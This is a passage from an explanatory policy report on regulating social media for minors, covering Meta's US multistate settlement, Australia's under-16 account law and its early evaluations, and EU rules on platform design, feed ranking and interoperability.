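| Separate claims over Facebook data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten instalments that depend on rivals | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

The often-quoted $16.7 billion covers only the two sets of instalments. Meta's figure of about $18 billion also includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

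Nobody knows yet whether the changes help. Meta has until late December 2026 to add prompts to stop scrolling and a choice of feed, and until about late February 2027 to make many of the other changes.

### Payments that depend on rivals

The settlement binds only Meta, but teenagers also use other companies' apps. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported averaging 1.9 hours a day on YouTube, 1.5 on TikTok and 0.9 on Instagram. A two-hour limit on Meta's apps therefore would not affect the typical teenager, and a heavy user who reached the limit could switch to TikTok. Meta itself says that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". The company has an interest in saying so, but adults who left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment did much the same.

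The negotiators tried to deal with this competitive trap by making some of the terms depend on what YouTube, TikTok and Snap do:

| | While any of the three stays out | If all three accept equivalent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Meta's apps | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both | 5 years | 10 years |

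A rival can accept the limits by signing an agreement with a state, or by adopting them voluntarily and having an auditor certify them. A state or federal law that imposes the limits also counts. In each case the rival needs comparable age checks and at least five years of outside audits. Any new platform that becomes popular enough with teenagers must meet the same conditions.

The $5.02 billion also depends on whether Meta's most profitable rivals pay. According to Meta, YouTube and TikTok would each have to match the conditional sum, and half of Meta's money depends on each. The payment condition doesn't apply to Snap because it is too small. If the conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

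As in the tobacco settlement, the states have a financial reason to pursue the companies that stay out. California would receive about $660 million more if the rivals joined and paid. In the tobacco case, states could reliably raise the outsiders' costs by passing escrow laws, but a law limiting teenagers' time on YouTube would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports that critics think courts would strike down some of Meta's new limits if a statute imposed them. If a company refuses to accept such limits in a settlement, the states may have no lawful way to impose them.

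Meta's incentives are also mixed. If its rivals joined, Meta would lose fewer teenagers to them, but it would owe another $5 billion and face tighter limits for longer. Meta has publicly appealed to TikTok and YouTube to join, but it would take on these extra obligations only if they accepted.

Meta's rivals have less reason to join its settlement than the small cigarette makers had to join the tobacco settlement. Joining would cost YouTube and TikTok billions, and by staying out they may gain some of the time that teenagers can no longer spend on Instagram. Lawsuits are the main pressure on them. Bell (2026), in *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*, suggests that the settlement could force the three companies to redesign their apps. None of them appears to have accepted its terms so far, although all three have settled some individual cases. Those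 settlements compensate particular plaintiffs, and a company can treat them as a business expense.

### Is the price high enough?

Each guaranteed annual instalment is about $1.17 billion, a substantial penalty compared with what Meta earns from American teenagers. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2023 that Instagram had earned about $4 billion from Americans aged 13 to 17 the year before. Some critics call the payment too small for a company of Meta's size. Each instalment is less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue, but most of that revenue has nothing to do with American teenagers.

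How Meta pays may matter more than how much it pays. A tobacco company owes more for every extra pack it sells, but Meta owes the same guaranteed sum whether teenagers spend ten minutes a day on Instagram or two hours. The payment therefore gives Meta no reason to make the app less absorbing within the limit. Any pressure to do so has to come from the behavioural terms, which makes the auditor more important than the money.

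Critics also complain that a dominant company has helped write the standard its competitors will have to meet, which some call "regulatory capture via litigation". The complaint has some merit, since the terms don't require Meta to stop using engagement-based ranking, and the exemption for long videos may suit some companies better than others. But Meta's competitors can reject the terms, and the agreement includes limits that Meta had not adopted on its own.

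Checking everyone's age also reduces privacy for adults as well as teenagers. The agreement requires Meta to delete data it collects solely for age checks once it no longer needs that data, with some exceptions for data about children under 13. The auditor will have to confirm that Meta deletes it.

### What courts do badly

Lawsuits are slow because they usually begin after someone has been harmed. Instagram launched in 2010, and the states settled with Meta 16 years later. That is still faster than tobacco, where the states settled 48 years after strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. An American settlement also doesn't directly help teenagers in other countries, though Meta could choose to offer them the same features.

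Courts are also poorly suited to systemic effects. K.G.M.'s jury had to decide whether certain products had harmed one woman. No jury could award her damages for Instagram's effect on the social life of her whole school, and a pupil who never used it would probably have no claim. A state can sue on behalf of everyone, as the tobacco states did, but the case against Meta rested largely on deceptive statements and children's data. A company could cause systemic effects even if it were honest about its product.

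A verdict or settlement does not resolve the scientific dispute about teenagers' mental health. Jurors in a civil case decide what is more likely than not true of one person, and a company may settle because a trial is expensive, unpredictable or embarrassing. The evidence is also weaker for the daily limit, the best-known part of Meta's deal, than for hiding likes and banning cosmetic filters, which target social comparison rather than total time.

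Settling early also cut short the disclosure of evidence. The tobacco companies had to publish their documents, but neither Meta's summary of the agreement nor *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, mentions a comparable release. Meta will instead share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent. Those users may differ from the teenagers researchers most need to study.

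The agreement does have some adaptive parts. Meta must give the auditor data on whether the prompts to stop scrolling work, and it loses a presumption of compliance if it doesn't consider changing the prompts. The accuracy targets for its own age checks tighten after two years. At the end of the first year, it must set a target for removing children under 13, which the auditor will assess.

The main limits, by contrast, tighten if rivals join, whether or not one hour turns out to be better for teenagers than two. If researchers found that the overnight block helped a great deal and the daily limit not at all, no scheduled review would require anyone to act on the finding. The parties could agree to a change, or one of them could ask the judge to modify the order because circumstances had changed. But judges don't normally rewrite an agreement just because better terms are available.

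The tobacco settlement shows how an agreement can fail to cover new products. Its marketing rules bound the cigarette makers that signed it, but not the e-cigarette company Juul. By 2019 more than a quarter of American high school students were vaping. Juul settled with over 30 states in 2022, after a new round of lawsuits. Meta's agreement does account for new social media platforms, but its definition of them leaves out AI chatbots, which are already the subject of separate lawsuits. The agreement therefore won't cover the time teenagers spend with a chatbot if they switch to one after reaching their two-hour limit.

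## Minimum ages for social media and the Australian evaluation

Meta's settlement did not bind its rivals, but a legislature can bind every large platform at once. Australia did this on 10 December 2025, when it became the first country to require social media companies to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Most children who had accounts kept them, at least at first, but children and parents began to see social media as less universal.

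### What the law requires

The Social Media Minimum Age Act covers services where people interact and post material, except those used mainly for messaging, gaming, health or education. Before it took effect, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, judged that the Act covered Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. If a company disputes this, a court would decide. Parents cannot give permission for an exception, so a child cannot point to other children whose parents have done so.

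The Act restricts accounts but not viewing. A 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, but can't lawfully have an account to follow people, post videos and build up a personal history.

The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s off, but it doesn't require a particular technology. As Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, platforms must find and deactivate children's existing accounts, stop children from opening new ones and respond to attempts to get around the checks. eSafety has told companies that asking users for their age is not enough on its own. The maximum fine for failing to take reasonable steps was originally A$49.5 million. Finding some children on a platform does not prove that it broke the law.

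Children and parents face no penalties. The companies decide who gets an account, and fining families would punish the people the law is supposed to help. Policing a few companies is also much easier than policing a million or more households.

### How platforms check ages

Age assurance takes three main forms. A platform can check a document such as a passport, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from behaviour. Meta, for example, uses AI to look for clues such as birthday parties and school grades in people's posts.

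Age estimates are least useful close to the age limit. Suppose a selfie test is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If the pass mark is 16, about 25% of children who have just turned 15 will pass, and about 25% of people who have just turned 17 will fail. Raising the pass mark to 18 would let through only about 2% of those 15-year-olds, but about 75% of the 17-year-olds, who are entitled to an account, would have to prove their age in another way, such as with documents.

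### The planned reviews

eSafety is running the main evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It surveyed families before the law took effect and will follow them for two years.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First survey, of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each | November–December 2025 |
| Three-month survey, of 1,021 of these pairs | March–April 2026 |
| Six-month survey | June–July 2026 |
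| Twelve-month survey | November–December 2026 |
| Deadline for the statutory review | December 2027 |
| Two-year survey | November–December 2027 |
| Final evaluation report | Early 2028 |

The evaluation will also use school test results, medical and prescription records, and phone-tracking data from volunteers, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). The Act requires the review, which a government department will lead. The review must assess whether the law has achieved its purpose and whether to adjust it.

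This is a better adaptive design than most of the American rules that McCray and colleagues examined, because Parliament committed to a review in advance and eSafety is collecting new evidence for it. An advisory group of 11 outside experts checks the work. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, the group includes Amy Orben, who wrote about recurring panics over technology.

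The design also has weaknesses. The review is due before the final report, so it will probably have to rely on the first year's surveys. Parliament does not have to act on the review's conclusions. eSafety both enforces the law and leads the study of its effects, which gives it some reason to blame poor results on the platforms rather than the law. Because the law took effect everywhere at once, researchers cannot compare Australian regions with and without it.

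### Accounts after three months

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results of the three-month survey for the 803 children who were still under 16. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, or by about a fifth. YouTube had the largest fall, from 33.2% to 23.3%. The small declines on Instagram and Facebook were not statistically significant.

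Use of the platforms fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, since children can watch without an account or borrow someone else's. About 13% of the children went from having an account to having none, but most of them still used a restricted platform. Only 3% of the children had both lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms.

The children were also a few months older by the second survey. Older children are more likely to have accounts, so the law may have prevented more accounts than the fall suggests. But some children may have become less willing to admit to an account they knew they weren't supposed to have.

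eSafety asked those who still had accounts how they had kept them, and they could give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

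eSafety concludes that the main problem was weak age checks by the platforms. This is probably right, but children cannot see everything a platform does. A system that wrongly infers from a girl's behaviour that she is 17 may never ask her age, and she would reasonably report that nobody had checked.

Children also used some other services more. The share who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of Pinterest grew from 16.6% to 21.8%, and use of Reddit, which unlike Pinterest was on eSafety's list, grew from 6.1% to 9.4%. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Some of these changes may be seasonal, because the first survey took place around the end of the Australian school year and the second during term.

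Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had stopped it. Publicity before the law took effect may also have made parents unusually watchful, which would have lowered the first figure. If children are hiding their use, those who run into trouble online may be less likely to ask their parents for help.

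### Changes in norms

The strongest argument for a collective rule is that it can weaken a product market trap by changing what children expect one another to do. eSafety asked about these expectations directly.

| Statement | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children: "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children: those without social media "are missing out" | 43.3% | 36.3% |
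| Parents: accounts are common among their child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |
| Parents: they feel pressure to conform to what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents: they worry their child will be left out if they don't follow other parents | 27.7% | 28.4% |

All of these changes except the last were statistically significant. One teenager told eSafety that they felt less left out "because more of my friends don't have social media now". Parents who use pledges have to build this reassurance school by school, whereas a national law can make a new norm known to everyone at once.

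The measure in the last row did not improve, which is a reason for caution because it comes closest to capturing the trap from a parent's point of view. The fall in pressure to conform also appeared mainly among parents of children aged 10 to 12, and many of those children had no account to lose. eSafety suggests that the shift may owe more to discussion of the law at home, in schools and in the media than to account removals. If so, it may not last, because a girl who stays off Instagram thinking her friends have left will soon find out if they haven't.

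Children and parents still disagree about the right age for an account. Children's average answer was 13.6, while parents' was about 15. About two-thirds of parents supported the law both before and after it took effect.

### A comparison around the sixteenth birthday

In a *BMJ* study, Barnes and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. About two-thirds had come across an age check, but the most common kind was only a request to state their age.

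The researchers then tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing people just under 16 with people just over it. The law covers a teenager aged 15 years and 11 months but not one two months older, and the two should otherwise be much alike. If the law is working, social media use should jump at 16. They found no clear jump in daily use or time spent. The p-values were at least 0.60, so if the law had no effect, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large 60% of the time or more.

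The law may still have had an effect. When the researchers planned the study, they calculated that 450 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%. They ended up with slightly fewer, and could easily have missed a fall of 10 or 15 percentage points. They also recruited many families through advertisements, newsletters and earlier research projects, so the participants may not be typical.

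The simple before-and-after figures look a little better for the law. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and hardly changed among those aged 12 and 13, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Barnes and colleagues consider the overall effect limited but uncertain, which seems fair.

The comparison at 16 also misses effects that spread between friends, as do experiments that pay individuals to quit Facebook. People just under and just over 16 often share classrooms and friends. If 15-year-olds left TikTok, their 16-year-old friends would have less reason to open it. Use would then fall in both groups, and the difference between them would understate the law's effect.

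### Why the effects on health are still unknown

eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing after three months. About 65% of children said the law had not affected them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before the law took effect, 43.8% had expected a negative effect.

These results are weak evidence on whether leaving social media improves health, because so few children left. Suppose losing every account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, more than the gain adults got from quitting Facebook. If 13% of children lost their accounts, the average for all children would rise by only 0.013 standard deviations. The smallest significant change in average scores that eSafety found on any question was about 0.09, seven times as large. Barnes and colleagues designed their study to measure social media use,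 not health, and they found no clear fall in use that could have affected health.

A benefit that depends on classmates leaving together would be even less likely to appear while most of them still have accounts. The early results therefore don't show whether a successful age limit would improve children's health. They are evidence, though, that passing a law doesn't ensure that everyone follows it. If platforms still can't keep most under-16s out after several years of enforcement, supporters will no longer be able to explain poor results by saying the policy hasn't been properly tried.

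Later surveys will have larger samples, and eSafety plans to compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them. That comparison will need care, because a child who finds a way back onto Instagram may differ from one who doesn't try.

### Later results and enforcement

eSafety does not appear to have published its six-month results by early December 2026. The best later evidence is a small study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, which Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes. In July 2026 researchers surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The law was evidently still leaking badly after seven months, though a sample this small cannot measure the leak precisely.

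In August, Meta reported that it had blocked more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and by December the total was 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That total is surprisingly high, because Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, and eSafety's first survey implies that they were using about 680,000 accounts on the two platforms. It must therefore include many dormant, duplicate or reopened accounts, younger children's accounts, or accounts that belonged to older people, so it is poor evidence of how many children have left.

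The government reacted to the early results without waiting for the statutory review. eSafety began investigating platforms in March. In June the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*. A Senate committee backed the bill in August, according to So's *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (2026).

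Reports differ on the current maximum fine. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says the government has doubled it to A$109.2 million. The Associated Press still gave A$49.5 million in November. Australian law sets fines in "penalty units", and an increase in the value of a unit could explain why the doubled figure exceeds A$99 million.

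On 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that eSafety was preparing to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to the Federal Court (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Nobody had filed a case at that point, and nobody seems to have filed one by early December. Although the enforcement powers were revised quickly, they were used slowly. The law had been in force for almost a year without a court penalty against any of the large platforms.

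### The case against age limits

Critics object that the law restricts children's rights. Children have political opinions and will soon be voters, and Australia's constitution implies a freedom of political communication. In November 2026 the High Court heard two challenges based on this freedom, one from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, and one from Reddit, which also raised privacy concerns (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). A government lawyer defended the law as a modest and justified limit on political expression.

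iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has also likened the law to minimum drinking ages. After American states raised the drinking age to 21, fewer young drivers died in crashes, even though many people under 21 kept drinking, so a law can do some good without perfect compliance. But teenagers do not use alcohol to follow the news or organise a protest, so the comparison does not address the objection about speech.

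Age checks affect adults' privacy too, because a platform cannot tell who is under 16 without also assessing older people. The Act bars platforms from making government identity documents the only option and requires them to destroy information collected for age checks once they have used it. These protections depend on companies and their contractors complying. In 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers had breached a contractor and might have obtained identity photos from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal against age decisions. Inferring age from behaviour avoids collecting documents, but it gives platforms another reason to analyse what people post.

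Meta argues that a phone's operating system or app store should check age once and pass the result to each app. This could reduce the number of companies that handle documents. It would also move the job from Meta to Apple and Google, and it would work less well on a shared family computer.

Some children will lose support they cannot easily replace. A gay teenager in a small town, or one with a rare illness, may know nobody nearby in the same position. The law's defenders can reply that messaging remains legal and that much public material, including news, is still visible without an account. The rise in messaging suggests that many children can keep up with their friends this way. Messaging is less helpful to a child who relies on strangers for support, because she has to find them before she can message them.

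Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in the Digital Freedom Project's case, fears social media but thinks the law will leave young people not knowing how to handle it. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research that gives some support to waiting, although it suggests that parents and schools may matter just as much. Children who start later probably differ in other ways too, so the benefit may not come from the delay.

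Perhaps the most serious objection is that an age limit leaves unsafe design in place. A teenager who turns 16 gets the same feed that the government considered too dangerous for 15-year-olds. Children who stay on a platform by claiming to be older may be worse off, because they can lose the protections of a teenager's account. Meta's American settlement instead lets teenagers stay but limits their hours and changes some features. A country could do both, and an age limit is no reason to delay making platforms safer, but it may reduce the pressure to do so if politicians treat the problem as solved.

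### Countries that have followed

Other governments began to follow Australia before its evaluation had produced any results. In June 2026 the British government announced that it would stop platforms from offering services to under-16s, which it aims to do in 2027. Some of its planned restrictions go beyond Australia's. France's National Assembly has passed a bill that sets a limit of 15 and provides for parental consent. Barnes and colleagues list Denmark, Malaysia, Poland, Slovenia and Spain among the countries considering similar proposals, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Greece, Norway and Türkiye.

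Copying an untested policy is risky, but different starting dates and age limits could provide some of the comparisons that Australia lacks. If Britain introduces its limit in 2027 and a similar country waits until 2029, researchers could compare teenagers in the two countries in the meantime, much as they compared colleges that got Facebook at different times. They would need to start surveying before the British rule takes effect and ask the same questions in both countries. France's version could also help show whether parental consent brings back the pressure on parents to allow what other parents allow.

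## Regulating feeds, data access and switching between platforms

An age limit decides who may have an account, but everyone above the limit still gets the same service. Governments can also change the service itself by making platforms look for the risks they create, regulating ranking and default settings, taxing platforms, or requiring them to open up to rivals. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest with the first two. By early December 2026 it had accused TikTok and Meta of harmful design, but it does not appear to have ordered either company to change its main feed.

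### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. These duties have applied since August 2023 and form a cycle much like that of adaptive governance.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The platform | It looks each year for "systemic risks", including risks to elections, mental health and children |
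| Mitigation | The platform | It takes reasonable and effective measures, such as changing its ranking |
| Audit | A firm the platform hires | It checks each year whether the platform has met its duties |
| Data access | Outside researchers | They study the risks with the platform's data |
| Decision | The European Commission | It accepts binding commitments, or finds a breach and can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover |

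The cycle mainly addresses late knowledge. The makers of leaded petrol could wait for critics to prove harm, but a large platform in the EU has to look for harm itself every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks. Because all the large platforms have the same duties, the cycle should also weaken the competitive trap. The act's "systemic risk" is broader than a systemic effect because it includes widespread harm to individual users.

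Platforms still control much of the process. When the first risk reports came out in late 2024, campaigners complained that the reports described many safeguards but gave few figures on whether they worked. Each platform also chooses and pays its own auditor, who mainly checks whether the platform has obeyed the law, so it could pass its audit without its users being any better off.

Outside researchers are therefore an important check. The DSA lets qualified researchers collect public data, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025 they can also apply to a national regulator for internal data, such as which posts the algorithm showed to which kinds of user. Before that, they mostly relied on what companies chose to share. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect.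 Platforms still supply the data, so it may still be inaccurate, but a company that supplies bad data now risks a fine.

### Findings, fines and commitments

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. Two months earlier, it had also accused Meta and TikTok of making public data too hard for researchers to get, but none of these cases was about how platforms rank content.

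The first major case about design concerned TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that the company can answer. The Commission argued that endless scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). It said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting its recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

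In July the Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion. In November the Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image is shown more and more of them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

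These cases are moving slowly. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024 and took almost two years to reach its first preliminary finding on design and more than two and a half to reach the second. According to IT-Online, TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. TikTok could then appeal to the EU's courts, and the feed under investigation may have changed many times by then.

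Companies can end a case sooner by offering commitments. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out. However, they concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), so they do not change the feed.

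The DSA has still changed some products. In 2024 TikTok permanently withdrew a scheme in the EU that gave users points, exchangeable for gift cards, for watching and liking videos. It did so about 100 days after the Commission opened its case. Collingridge would have expected such a quick withdrawal, because the scheme was new and TikTok earned little from it.

The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. TikTok's version shows videos popular locally and around the world. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Meta had made its version too hard to use, partly because Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to respect users' choice. A digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, brought the case, so enforcement of the DSA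 does not depend entirely on the Commission.

There is little evidence that any of this has reduced harm. A feed without profiling helps only the people who choose it, and the default is still the feed companies prefer. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that meaningful reform needs clear binding rules instead of quick fixes. This seems right for the default feed, although a final decision against TikTok could work like a binding rule if rivals made the same changes to avoid a similar case.

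### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed more specific rules in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, which would apply only 12 months after entering into force. It covers every business that deals with consumers online, not just large platforms. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

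The proposal would ban ten deceptive practices, such as fake notifications. It mostly requires only an off switch for autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, which reward people for using an app every day. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports that the Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models. She works for a digital rights group that wanted stricter rules.

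Her complaint has force because defaults strongly affect what people choose. For years iPhone owners could turn off tracking by advertisers in their settings, but most never did. In 2021 Apple made apps ask for permission first, and most people refused. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. The Commission itself said in February that TikTok's parental controls might not work, because they take time and skill to set up, and the same could be true of an off switch.

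An off switch can still help people who want to use it. In an experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave volunteers a tool for limiting their time on certain apps, and their use of those apps fell by about 16%. Such a tool helps people with poor self-control, but it doesn't solve the product market trap.

A regulator does not need to show that autoplay causes a disorder to let people decide whether they want it. ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, fairly objects to the word "addiction", because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and a test of "excessive" use could also make books and television addictive. It is harder to say how much the rule would achieve. The Commission estimates that its proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, but this is a forecast.

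The proposal does have a strong adaptive element, because the Commission could update the rules on deceptive and addictive design through delegated acts, without a whole new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and would extend it to the whole list of banned practices. If the Commission uses the power, the rules would be quicker to revise than the DSA cases have been to decide. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, notes that lawmakers and consumer groups already accuse the Commission of failing to enforce the rules it has.

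### Better rankings and defaults

A regulator that wanted to change the default feed would need to know what to replace it with. The simplest option is to show the newest posts first, but this rewards whoever posts most often, and on Facebook it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources.

*Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by Alex Moehring and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, recommends that platforms rank content by its long-term value to users, and argues against treating chronological feeds as the remedy. Long-term value here means what people say on reflection was worth their time, or what keeps them satisfied over many months. The report also recommends that companies disclose the main data and weights behind their rankings and offer feeds designed for long-term value, which should be the default for minors.

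The report also recommends long-term holdout experiments. A platform would exempt a random group of users from its design changes for a year or so, then publish how they compared with everyone else. Platforms already run such tests privately. Publishing the results would address the information problem, because a two-week test can show that autoplay increases viewing but not whether people later regret it. Like other experiments on individuals, holdouts would miss effects that reach users through other people.

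Some companies have tested changes of this kind:

- Facebook once gave an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like. Its staff found that posts which attracted many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. According to documents reported by the *Washington Post*, Facebook cut the weight to zero in 2020, and users saw less misinformation and graphic violence without using Facebook less.
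- In 2020 Facebook trained a model on users' ratings of posts as "good" or "bad for the world" and showed fewer of the bad ones. The *New York Times* reported that this worked but that people opened Facebook less often. The company chose a weaker version.
- Facebook also tried sending some users far fewer notifications. They visited less at first, but after about a year they were visiting more and were more satisfied.

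These results come from the company's own tests, and it had reasons to publicise the last one. They suggest that how much a company loses by improving its feed depends on the change and on how long the test lasts. The second test is an example of the competitive trap, or at least of a company refusing to accept a loss in use for a benefit it could measure. A binding rule is most useful for changes that reduce use, since companies can make the others without losing money.

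Independent tests support this. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people in 2023 with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but so did the number of posts from the other side.

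Ranking for approval across divided groups, or bridging, tries to avoid that side effect. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. The software does not simply count votes. It predicts each rating as

baseline + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and estimates all of these values from the ratings themselves. Suppose that raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1 and are equally generous, and that the baseline is 0.3. Four-fifths of raters are on the +1 side. Everyone on that side approves of note P (a rating of 1) and everyone on the other side rejects it (0), while both sides give note Q an average of 0.8. Each note has an average rating of 0.8, so a simple vote would be a tie. But the formula explains P's ratings by a slant of 0.5 and a quality of 0.2, while Q has no slant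 and a quality of 0.5. X generally shows notes with a quality score of at least 0.4, so it would show only Q.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that people reposted a misleading post 46% less after a note appeared on it than they otherwise would have. But most proposed notes never reach the score required to appear, and many others appear only after the post has spread. These findings are also about labels on posts and may not apply to a whole feed ranked by bridging, which could be dull or easy to manipulate.

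Changing notification defaults is simpler. In a two-week experiment with 237 people in India, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues found that those who received their phone notifications in three batches a day felt less stressed and more in control than those who received them as usual. People who got no notifications benefited little and felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out, as one would expect if only they went without. Bursztyn and colleagues favour notification defaults that would still let people choose to receive more. They would also like regulators to examine whether platforms use notifications to push the posts people most fear missing.

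### Interoperability and the limits of competition

Interoperability, which lets people on different services reach each other, is mainly a remedy for lock-in. For example, you can change your phone company and still call your friends. Since 2003, most Americans have also been able to keep their mobile number when they switch. Minsoo Park estimated that this number portability lowered prices modestly, by about 1% for the smallest plans and 5–7% for larger ones.

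The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask. In November 2025 WhatsApp announced that its European users could exchange messages with users of two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. The act does not require social networks to connect with rivals, though the Commission must consider extending the duty to them when it reviews the law. The act also requires the largest platforms to let users transfer their data continuously to other services. This is of limited use because moving a list of a user's Instagram friends to another service does not let the user reach them from there.

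American attempts have made less progress. The ACCESS Act, a federal bill that would require large platforms to interoperate, was still in a Senate committee in mid-2026, and Bursztyn and colleagues note that earlier versions failed despite support from both parties. In 2025 Utah passed a law requiring social media companies, from July 2026, to let users share their data and contacts with other services through open protocols.

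An open protocol is a public set of rules for exchanging messages, like the ones behind email. Mastodon, which uses a protocol called ActivityPub, consists of thousands of servers with different owners, and a user of one can follow people on another. Someone who moves to a new server can take their followers along, but not their old posts. Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, which stores a person's identity and posts separately from the app, so in principle users can switch to another company and keep everything. However, Bluesky itself still hosts most of its users.

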